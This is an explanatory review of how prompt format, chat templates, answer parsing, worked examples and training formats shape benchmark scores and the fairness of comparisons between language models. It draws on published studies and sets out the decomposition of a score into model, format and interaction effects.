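# Prompt format, training and the fairness of comparisons between language models

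## What does it mean for a test prompt to match a model's training?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed method of marking. To run a benchmark, they must turn each item into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and they can do this in many ways. The prompt format is everything about how a prompt presents a task apart from the task's content: layout, labels, separators, instructions, worked examples and the required form of the answer.

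Format match is how closely a test prompt's format resembles the formats in a model's training. Models are trained on different text and exercises, so a format that is very common in one model's training may be rare in another's. Giving every model the same prompt therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

### Where models meet formats

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a bare question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur in documents. In post-training, developers use fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning to turn the base model into one that follows instructions or acts as an agent.

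Post-training usually introduces a chat template, a set of fixed markers that wrap user and assistant messages in the training data and later in normal use. In the template for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, markers open and close each message, a header gives the speaker's role, and the model's output goes into separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. OpenAI's guide to the template says that the models were trained on this format and that without it gpt-oss "will not work correctly". OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* adds that wrongly formatted prompts can cause a cascade of problems in the output. OpenAI gives no measurements with these warnings. Most users never see the template because the service they use applies it, but an evaluator who runs the model directly has to apply it correctly.

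Evaluators rely on worked examples to show a base model which task it faces. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, describe the usual construction: an instruction, then several solved items, then the new item with its answer left empty, all in one format. They use "format" narrowly, to mean the field names (such as "Passage"), the separators after them, the capitalisation and the numbering of options. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared five examples with none on small base models in four languages, and five gave the better signal in 70% of the pairings. They judged the signal by whether scores rise as training proceeds, stand clear of chance and rank models stably, not by whether accuracy is higher.

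### One question in three formats

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, illustrate the two common formats with a school science question. Reworded slightly, the plain completion looks like this:

```
Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of?
Answer:
```

The evaluator attaches "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn and records how probable the model makes each one as a continuation. This is cloze evaluation. The score of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

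score(answer) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Cloze evaluation scores each answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so long answers start at a disadvantage. To correct for this, evaluators often divide the sum by the number of characters in the answer, or subtract the log-probability that the answer has without the question. Cloze evaluation requires very little of the model beyond what pretraining taught it. But the model never sees the alternatives, so it cannot weigh them against each other, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

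The lettered format puts the options in the prompt:

```
Question: What is the Earth's core mostly made of?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

Now the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. Besides identifying the core as iron, the model has to find iron in the list, match it to its letter and produce that letter instead of the word. Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores the full answer text, which removes only the labelling step.

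The remaining format suits a post-trained model. The prompt begins with the marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the question, its lettered options, and an instruction to end the reply with a line that reads "Answer:" and a letter. It ends with the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model writes a free-form reply, and a parser, a small program that usually works by matching a text pattern, searches it for the letter. Besides knowing the fact and matching it to the right letter, the model has to follow the instruction, even after several paragraphs of reasoning, and finish before it hits the length limit.

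Prompts vary even within this last format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared the prompts that four software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Two of the prompts require the "Answer:" line, another requires only the letter of the chosen option, and the fourth only tells the model to think step by step. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that cannot be distinguished from noise on such a small benchmark. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt now matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks, but that this does not hold for agent benchmarks.

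An agent test has the model edit files, run commands or search the web over many steps. A model cannot do this alone, because it only produces text. The harness is the software around it: the tools and their descriptions, the memory of earlier steps, the error messages and the rules for stopping. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that for some products "harness" means everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful here, because changing any of these parts changes what the model receives or what it can do. Anthropic treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and distinguishes both from an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that runs and grades a test. A native harness is one that the model's developer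 ships for it. Developers also use harnesses during training to generate the attempts from which the model learns, so a test harness, like a question layout, can resemble or differ from the one used in training.

### Three sources of a low score

Suppose a model scores 25% on four-option questions, about what it would get by guessing. The model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but not show it with this prompt format, or it may answer correctly but the parser may miss the answer.

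Getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of is called elicitation, and both lettered and cloze prompts can fail at it. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 throughout its pretraining on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Until roughly 400 billion tokens of training, its lettered scores stayed at chance, while its cloze scores were already above chance. Anyone who looked only at the lettered scores would have concluded that the model had learned none of the material. Cloze prompts can also understate a model's ability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the much stronger Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

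Parser losses are easier to confirm, because somebody can read the replies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end every reply with "Final answer:" and compared pattern-matching scores with the verdicts of a judge model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B scored 30.4 points lower under pattern matching than under the judge, and 29.0 of those points came from replies that the parser could not read. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B followed the required format almost perfectly but still lost 28.7 points, because its answers were wordier than the reference answers. These losses vary between models, so they also change rankings. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places under pattern matching and Gemma-3 4B rose 6.

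Trivial formatting details can cause answer extraction to fail. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of replies from most models but on only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for mathematics answers that assumes English decimal points and therefore misreads French and German numbers. Using the probability of the first token instead avoids the parser but causes other problems with chat models. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens, and the two methods picked different options on about half the questions.

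Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that a mathematics score should not depend to an unknown degree on how well a model keeps to a required format. They grant that keeping to a format is itself a skill, as it certainly is for a model whose output feeds another program.

### What a shared format cancels

Let S(m,f) be the score that model m would get under format f with enough questions to make chance variation negligible. Over any chosen set of models and formats, it splits into four parts:

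S(m,f) = μ + a(m) + b(f) + c(m,f)

Here μ is the average score over all models and formats. The model effect a(m) is model m's average minus μ, and the format effect b(f) is format f's average minus μ. The model-format interaction c(m,f) is what remains of the score after subtracting μ, a(m) and b(f), so it is specific to the pairing of m with f. By construction, the interactions sum to zero across formats for each model and across models for each format.

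Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a fuller version with terms for individual questions, sampling temperature and repeated runs. This version comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that splits test scores into their sources of variation. Messing counts different harnesses as prompt variants, so the same algebra applies to agents.

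Now compare models A and B under one shared format and subtract:

S(A,f) − S(B,f) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A,f) − c(B,f)]

The average μ and the format effect b(f) appear in both scores, so they cancel. A format that lowers every model's score by ten points therefore does not affect the comparison. The interactions do not cancel, because A's interaction with the format is a separate quantity from B's. If the two models are tested in different formats, b(f) does not cancel either. This happens when an evaluator compares base models with instruction-tuned models under the convention in *Global PIQA* (2025), which scores base models by cloze and instruction-tuned models by their written answers.

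Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

| Invented scores (%) | Cloze | Lettered | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 70 | 66 |
| Model B | 56 | 80 | 68 |
| Format's average | 59 | 75 | 67 |

The model effects are −1 for A and +1 for B, and the format effects are −8 for cloze and +8 for lettered. These effects predict a score of 67 − 1 − 8 = 58 for A under cloze. A scores 62, so the interaction is +4. The same calculation gives interactions of −4 for A with letters, −4 for B under cloze and +4 for B with letters. A therefore leads by 6 points under cloze (−2 + 8 = 6) and trails by 10 with letters (−2 − 8 = −10). The order reverses even though each comparison used the same prompt format for both models. The 16-point difference between the format averages does not contribute to the reversal. With two models and two formats, the order reverses whenever the interaction's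 contribution to the gap (8 points here) exceeds the difference between the model effects (2 points).

Published scores show that prompt format can change the gap between two models. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge results for Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, both with 25 worked examples. The models scored 59.4% and 60.2% in the cloze format, and 67.6% and 78.6% when they answered with letters. The gap grew from 0.8 to 11 points, though neither model had changed. Sclar and colleagues found that a change of format can also reverse the ranking of models on question benchmarks. The same algebra applies to agents in different harnesses.

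The size of the interaction depends on how much the formats differ. Messing found that all the prompt terms together made up only 2.7% of the variance of an MMLU estimate, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. But Messing's variants must keep the answer format and scoring method constant, so the estimate covers only rewordings, not a switch from cloze to letters.

### Other causes of an interaction

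Format match is only one possible cause of an interaction between model and format, so observing an interaction does not prove a match. The parser alone would produce an interaction from the DeepSeek replies with missing spaces. Tokenisation could also produce one. Gu and colleagues point out that most tokenisers encode a letter at the start of a line differently from the same letter after a space, so a careless layout could hurt some models and not others. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a strong model has less room than a weak one to gain from an easier format. With few questions, noise can also look like an interaction.

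A better match also does not guarantee a better score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a test of six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with the same worked example in every prompt. Adding each model's native chat template lowered accuracy for all six. A plain prompt with a worked example may resemble pretraining text closely enough to work better, but the test could not separate that explanation from others.

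Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the training format. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on a single template for Japanese tasks carried some of their skill over to other templates, but their scores often shifted when the test required a different answer format from the one used in training.

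## Does the same prompt format help some models and hurt others?

On single-question benchmarks, researchers have repeatedly found formats that raise one model's score and lower another's, and the choice of format sometimes determines which model scores higher. The largest effects involve small models or models from 2023 and 2024, and some are due in large part to scoring methods that mark right answers wrong. For large models answering simple questions, trivial layout changes now seem to change scores by only a few points, but worked examples in the prompt can still lower a reasoning model's score by much more.

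### Searching for the best and worst layout

Sclar and colleagues measured how far a score can move when only trivial details of layout change. Their program, FormatSpread, builds formats from a small grammar that can vary everything they count as format except the words of the field names. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same field names, whatever the capitalisation, as these do:

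```
Passage: [text]
Answer: [answer]
```

```
PASSAGE- [text] || ANSWER- [answer]
```

Extra rules exclude combinations people are unlikely to write, such as a line break after each field name with only a space between fields.

Running every format on every question would be expensive. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the others. It samples some formats at random, then spends half of a fixed budget of questions looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy:

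accuracy ~ Beta(α + S, β + N − S)

N is the number of questions the program has tried with that format, S is the number the model got right, and α and β encode a prior guess. In each round, the program draws a random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. When it looks for the worst format, it picks the lowest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, soon stops testing formats that are clearly mediocre but still tests formats with little data. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

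Sclar and colleagues ran FormatSpread on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spreads remained with larger models, additional examples and instruction tuning. Chance cannot produce a gap of 76 points, but it could account for some of a typical spread, because the highest of ten noisy scores always exceeds the lowest.

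Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another. A single model's spread therefore does not consist entirely of the format effect b(f), which cancels when two models share a format. They also calculated how often a lead of at least two points under one format became a lead of at least two points for the other model under a different format. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, this happened 14.1% of the time, and both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the figures were 14.0% and 47%. These are reversals on individual tasks, so a leaderboard that averages dozens of tasks would probably reverse less often.

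In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models on four text-classification datasets and also found that the best template for one model was often not the best for another. They looked for labels or separators that evaluators could simply avoid, but found none. The best template sometimes combined parts that did poorly on average.

### JSON and Markdown

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, changed the layout much more visibly. They wrote the same instructions, examples and question in plain text, in Markdown (light markup for headings and lists), and in YAML and JSON (two notations for structured data). They then tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. OpenAI has since superseded all four models, but the results show very clearly how an interaction between model and format can distort a comparison.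 On MMLU, GPT-3.5 did best with JSON and worst with Markdown, while GPT-4 did the opposite:

| MMLU accuracy (%) | JSON | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 59.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 (1106-preview) | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4's lead | 14.2 | 31.2 |

GPT-4 scores higher with both formats, but its lead is more than twice as large with Markdown as with JSON. The two models' average score hardly changes (66.8 with JSON and 65.6 with Markdown), so anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the format is unimportant. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the model effects put GPT-4 ahead by 22.7 points, and the interactions reduce that lead by 8.5 points with JSON and increase it by 8.5 with Markdown.

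The preference looks stable within a model line. The other GPT-3.5 version, which has a different limit on input length, scored 59.4 with JSON and 50.7 with Markdown. The other GPT-4 version also did best with Markdown and worst with JSON, though the difference was only 3.5 points.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the prompt format changed which model scored higher. With plain text, GPT-4 (32k-0613) solved 76.2% of the problems and GPT-3.5 (0613) solved 40.2%. With JSON, GPT-4 solved 22.0% and GPT-3.5 solved 59.8%. Averaging the two formats would not fix the comparison, because the models would then look equally good at programming, with 50.0% for GPT-3.5 and 49.1% for GPT-4. The JSON prompt probably led GPT-4 to reply with something other than complete, usable code, rather than making it worse at programming. The 1106-preview version of GPT-4 scored between 82.9% and 86.6% in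 all four formats.

The MMLU replies give a similar hint. GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of the questions when the prompt changed from Markdown to JSON, even with sampling randomness turned off. Two unrelated test-takers with accuracies of 60% and 50% would both be right on about 30% of the questions. The 16% figure therefore probably reflects differences in how the model phrased its replies as well as in which option it chose.

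On some tasks, format affected the models in similar ways. When translating C# code into Java, all four models did best with JSON and worst with plain text. Even on this task, the 1106-preview version of GPT-4 scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-3.5 with JSON but 0.7 points lower with plain text.

He et al. chose the GPT models partly because OpenAI does not disclose how it trained them. Their results show that the effect of prompt format depends on the model, but they cannot show that GPT-3.5 was trained on more JSON or that GPT-4 was trained on more Markdown.

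### "Let's think step by step"

The reason to expect training to matter is clearer for instructions about reasoning. A model that begins its reply with the answer has to produce it without any written intermediate results. If it writes the steps first, every later token can depend on them. In 2022, researchers found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough to make many models write the steps first. Developers have since added many worked solutions to post-training, and models trained this way write out steps unprompted, so the phrase should help them less.

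Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, compared three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mathstral-7B is a specialist in multi-step mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general model that also does well on reasoning benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model with no particular training for reasoning. The scores with worked examples come from a lenient scoring method, in which the model has to restate its final answer as a single number:

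| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 |

The phrase added 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen and 14.1 for Llama, which cut Mathstral's lead over Llama from 16.5 points to 4.7. Llama had more room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the phrase also eliminated a larger share of Llama's errors (43%) than of Mathstral's (14%).

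One problem, about how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill, illustrates the mechanism. The correct answer is 15 litres. Mathstral works through numbered steps and gets 15. Llama starts with "16 liters", reaches 15 partway through its explanation, then keeps calculating and returns to the wrong answer. Pushkin and colleagues picked this problem to show the contrast, and they note that Llama sometimes writes good step-by-step solutions without being asked.

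Consistent with this pattern, OpenAI tells customers in *Reasoning best practices* that its o-series reasoning models "require different prompts" from its GPT models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advised against using "think step by step" with the o-series models because their training already includes chains of reasoning. This is a developer's advice about its own products, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

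Instructions that do not change how a model works through a problem seem to affect its total score much less. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, but these changes balanced out over the whole benchmark. Removing the line that specified the answer's format did lower performance.

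An instruction can also raise a score without making the model better at the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is a benchmark in which models plan experiments to tell competing hypotheses apart. An explicit four-step instruction raised the score for predictive reasoning in all nine models tested. The score for designing experiments that separate the hypotheses changed less, and not in the same direction for every model. According to the paper, a model may score higher because it states its predictions more explicitly, even though the experiments it proposes are no better.

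### Worked examples

Many evaluators give worked examples to post-trained models as well as base models, and developers still report scores from such prompts. In the GSM8K results above, eight worked examples from the benchmark's own training set raised Llama's score by 12.5 points and lowered Mathstral's by 10.8. Mathstral leads Llama by 16.5 points when the prompt contains only the question but trails by 6.8 when the examples are added.

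Pushkin and colleagues suspected that Mathstral was losing points because it had to imitate somebody else's style. They replaced the benchmark's solutions with ones each model had written itself, keeping only those with a correct final answer. With eight of its own solutions in the prompt, Mathstral scored 83.3%, almost the same as with no examples. Llama scored lower with its own solutions than with the benchmark's (75.8% against 79.8%), presumably because it often skips the steps. Its score rose to 82.0% with solutions it had written after "Let's think step by step".

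This is some of the best evidence on single questions that format match matters, because the style of the examples changes while their number stays the same. The control is imperfect, though. Pushkin and colleagues kept only correct solutions, which also changed which problems appeared as examples, and a model's own solutions may differ from the benchmark's in quality as well as style. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) provides similar evidence. Examples answered by stronger models generally worked better than the standard ones, and with six examples answered by a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B beat its own score without examples on a harder mathematics benchmark. In most configurations, however, leaving the examples out worked about as well or better.

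The effect of examples also depends on what they leave out. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, adding three examples to the prompt made models notably worse at mathematical and scientific reasoning but helped most of them with question answering and summarisation. The reasoning examples gave only final answers, and the paper's hypothesis is that models copied this pattern and stopped writing out their reasoning.

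Examples can hurt a reasoning model even when they match the style of its training. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. For each test question, the researchers retrieved similar problems with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and put them in the prompt. Accuracy fell for all five models, including the two trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but accuracy fell in every case.

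Wang and colleagues found that when models failed, they had often treated the new problem as if it were the example, copying intermediate steps and sometimes the conclusion from a problem that only looked similar. In other cases, they failed to apply a useful method from the example to the new problem. So an example can match the style of a model's training perfectly and still hurt its performance, because the content misleads the model. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek tests its reasoning models without examples to avoid this kind of harm.

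By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that worked examples or "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy in 72% of cases across seven small and mid-sized reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks. But the baseline scores look wrong. When the prompt contained only the question, the 32-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 series scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%. Many replies had fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, and on AIME the larger model second-guessed itself more than 400 times per problem on average. The plain prompt apparently failed to start normal reasoning in several models, and the examples may have fixed that. The 8-billion-parameter model, whose baseline scores looked more normal, did worse with examples on four of the six benchmarks.

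Knowing whether a model is a reasoning model is also not enough to predict how much worked examples will hurt it. *Absurd World* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that makes real-world rules absurd, reports lower scores with worked examples for nearly all its models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the set of rules. On one set, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the paper does not class as a reasoning model, dropped from 89% to 67%. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed near perfect throughout.

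### How much of this is bad scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. When they scored answers conventionally, switching the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. New labels are unlikely to change which models know more school science, so this result gives their argument good support.

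They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the form of answer requested. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options. The alternative let the model write a reply and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

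To see whether rankings were stable, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. With four models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1, two neighbours swapping places give 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1. For the same four open models, the averages were:

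| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On ARC-Challenge, almost all the instability disappeared. The standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results, and the judges' verdicts closely matched human annotators'. On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were already stable (0.96) and the judge made no real difference. Careful rule-based scoring can therefore also produce stable rankings.

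The GSM8K experiment contains an even starker case of bad scoring, which made a single worked example appear to ruin Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's arithmetic. With that example in the prompt, the model scored 3.0% when Pushkin and colleagues searched its reply for the benchmark's own answer marker, and 86.9% when they asked it to restate its answer as a number.

Several findings still hold despite the objection. On GPQA Diamond, the average correlation with a judge was only 0.50, lower than the 0.60 that would result if two separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. Adding the three proprietary models raised it to 0.90, probably because a change of template rarely moves a weak model past a much stronger one. Models of nearly equal ability swap ranks more easily, although on a short benchmark they can also do so by chance.

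Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template on only 52% of the questions. This does not prove that Gemma-2 has a preferred format, because a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt, and its total score can stay the same.

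Hua and colleagues also changed more than the scoring. In the multiple-choice tests, they compared option probabilities with written replies. These measure different behaviour, so the judge was not just accepting right answers that a parser had missed. Their templates did not turn prompts into JSON or add reasoning examples, so their results do not show what happens in those cases. For example, Mathstral's loss with eight worked examples cannot be a scoring artifact of this kind, because the model scored 73.0% whether Pushkin and colleagues searched for the marker or asked for the number.

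Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested eight small models on 52 tasks with the same kind of layout changes as FormatSpread. For every model, scores were less stable when written answers had to match the reference exactly than when option probabilities were used. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations across formats were 32 points with written answers and 3 points with probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11 and 6. So exact matching produces a lot of artificial sensitivity, as Hua and colleagues would expect, but option probabilities are not always the unstable method. One possible reason is that every prompt included two examples in the format under test, which made clear what an answer should look like.

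### Where the effect has shrunk

Seleznyov and colleagues also ran ten of their tasks on two models that were near the frontier in 2025:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 |

The larger models were several times less sensitive to layout, although their scores on a single task could still differ by as much as 8 to 10 points between formats. These differences matter more when the models being compared have similar scores. DeepSeek V3 leads GPT-4.1 by 11.7 points on average. Even if one of these formats were the best for GPT-4.1 and the worst for DeepSeek V3 on every task, it would reduce that lead by at most 7.7 points, but an effect of that size could reverse a lead of three points. Ten classification and multiple-choice tasks are also a narrow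 basis for conclusions about large models in general.

Epoch AI's six-point range for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond comes from a reasoning model at its high reasoning setting. An accuracy of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated a single setup. The test therefore rules out a swing as large as the one in He and colleagues' HumanEval results, but it could easily miss a real effect of two or three points. With only one model, it also cannot show whether a prompt that suits gpt-oss would put a competing model at a disadvantage.

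Epoch AI observes that the GPQA Diamond scores published by developers match those from independent runs, which is more reassuring for comparisons. Evaluation libraries use different prompts, so some of those scores should disagree if the choice of prompt strongly favoured particular models.

Developers still tailor prompts to models, however. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises customers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and to start from the smallest prompt that works, rather than carrying over every instruction they wrote for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. That advice is for production systems that use tools, search long documents and write code, where a prompt contains far more than a question and four answer options.

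## How does training tie a skill to a format?

Researchers can find out where a format preference comes from by training a model in one format and testing it in others. In the clearest case so far, training raised a small model's success rate on household tasks from 7% to 56%, but lowered it from 14% to 3% when the model had to write its tool calls in a different form.

### What the training objective covers

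Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren (2026), in *CaLLM*, a system for teaching one model a series of tasks, use the standard loss:

loss = −Σ log P(token | formatted prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

The loss is the answer's cloze score with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises that score. The prompt is only a condition, so the model does not learn to write it, and the loss has no term for the same question in another layout.

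Training in one format can still change behaviour in another, because both use the same weights. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on answer y with the prompt in format f. The log-probability of the same answer in format g then changes by approximately

Δ log P(y | prompt in g) ≈ η · ∇log P(y | prompt in f) · ∇log P(y | prompt in g)

Each gradient ∇ lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability. The second dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the same changes to the weights help in both formats, the sum is positive and the skill carries over. If the formats depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and training in f has almost no effect in g. If the sum is negative, training in f makes the answer less likely in g. This approximation cannot predict the final result, because real training takes many steps, but the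 training loss can fall in all three cases.

Reinforcement learning has the same gap. Instead of copying a given answer, the model makes its own attempts, and a program scores them. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, set out a common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt earns a reward r, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method then compares each attempt with the group's average:

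A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

A is the advantage, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For each token of an attempt, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − β · KL

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow band around 1 to limit the size of each update. KL measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for that drift.

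Every quantity in this objective comes from attempts in the training format. The KL penalty measures drift only in contexts that the training prompt or harness produced, so the model can drift in other formats, and forget skills there, without penalty. The model also learns nothing from the rewards when all attempts at a task fail, because every advantage is then zero, so it can't learn from them in an unfamiliar format where it never succeeds.

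### Early signs of template overfitting

Yu, Wang and colleagues examined what fine-tuning adds to a model's reasoning in *ALERT* (2022). They fine-tuned Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, on ten datasets. They trained one version to give only answers and another to give answers with explanations. They tested both versions and the original models on 20 datasets, using five prompt templates. The templates differed in whether they included an instruction, a request for a short explanation or the phrase "let's think step by step".

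Models trained only on answers sometimes did worse than the original models. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on explanations gained 15.2 points on a measure of overlap with the reference answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models overfit to the template, and that varied explanations reduce the problem. They found no strong relationship between how much models gained on a test dataset and how closely its vocabulary resembled the fine-tuning data.

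The comparison only partly supports that conclusion, because four of the five test templates include worked examples with explanations, which the answer-only models had not learned to write. Both the layout and the kind of answer were therefore unfamiliar to those models. The main score also takes each model's best result across the five templates, so it understates how much a mismatch between training and test formats lowers performance.

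### Removing the chat template

Chat templates allow a more direct test, because an evaluator can remove the markers without changing the model or the question. Wang, Bai and colleagues did this for eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (2024). They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked each model to retrieve it. The score was the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the first 100 tokens of the reply, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

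Most of the instruction-tuned models made more errors with their chat template than their base models did. When Wang and colleagues removed the template, the errors fell, in some cases below the base model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat missed 7.9% of the keywords with the template and 4.2% without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so fine-tuning had not erased the ability to find the sentence.

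The markers may interfere by shifting the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. With the template in place, every model put less weight on the user's text and more on the assistant's. Wang and colleagues then scaled down the weights on everything except the user's text in two Llama-2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this produced a little under half the gain that came from removing the template. They chose the strength of the intervention on the same retrieval task, so the result probably overstates the benefit, and the intervention slightly lowered scores on a reading test that also requires arithmetic. The shift in attention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

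Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn to neglect the text between the user markers because of their training examples. Many instruction datasets contain questions that the model can already answer from memory, so it can lower the loss without using much of that text. They added a special token to training instructions whose answers did depend on the supplied text. With that token in the prompt, these models did better on tasks that require reading than models with ordinary fine-tuning. The token gives no information about any particular question, but training had associated it with using the supplied text to answer.

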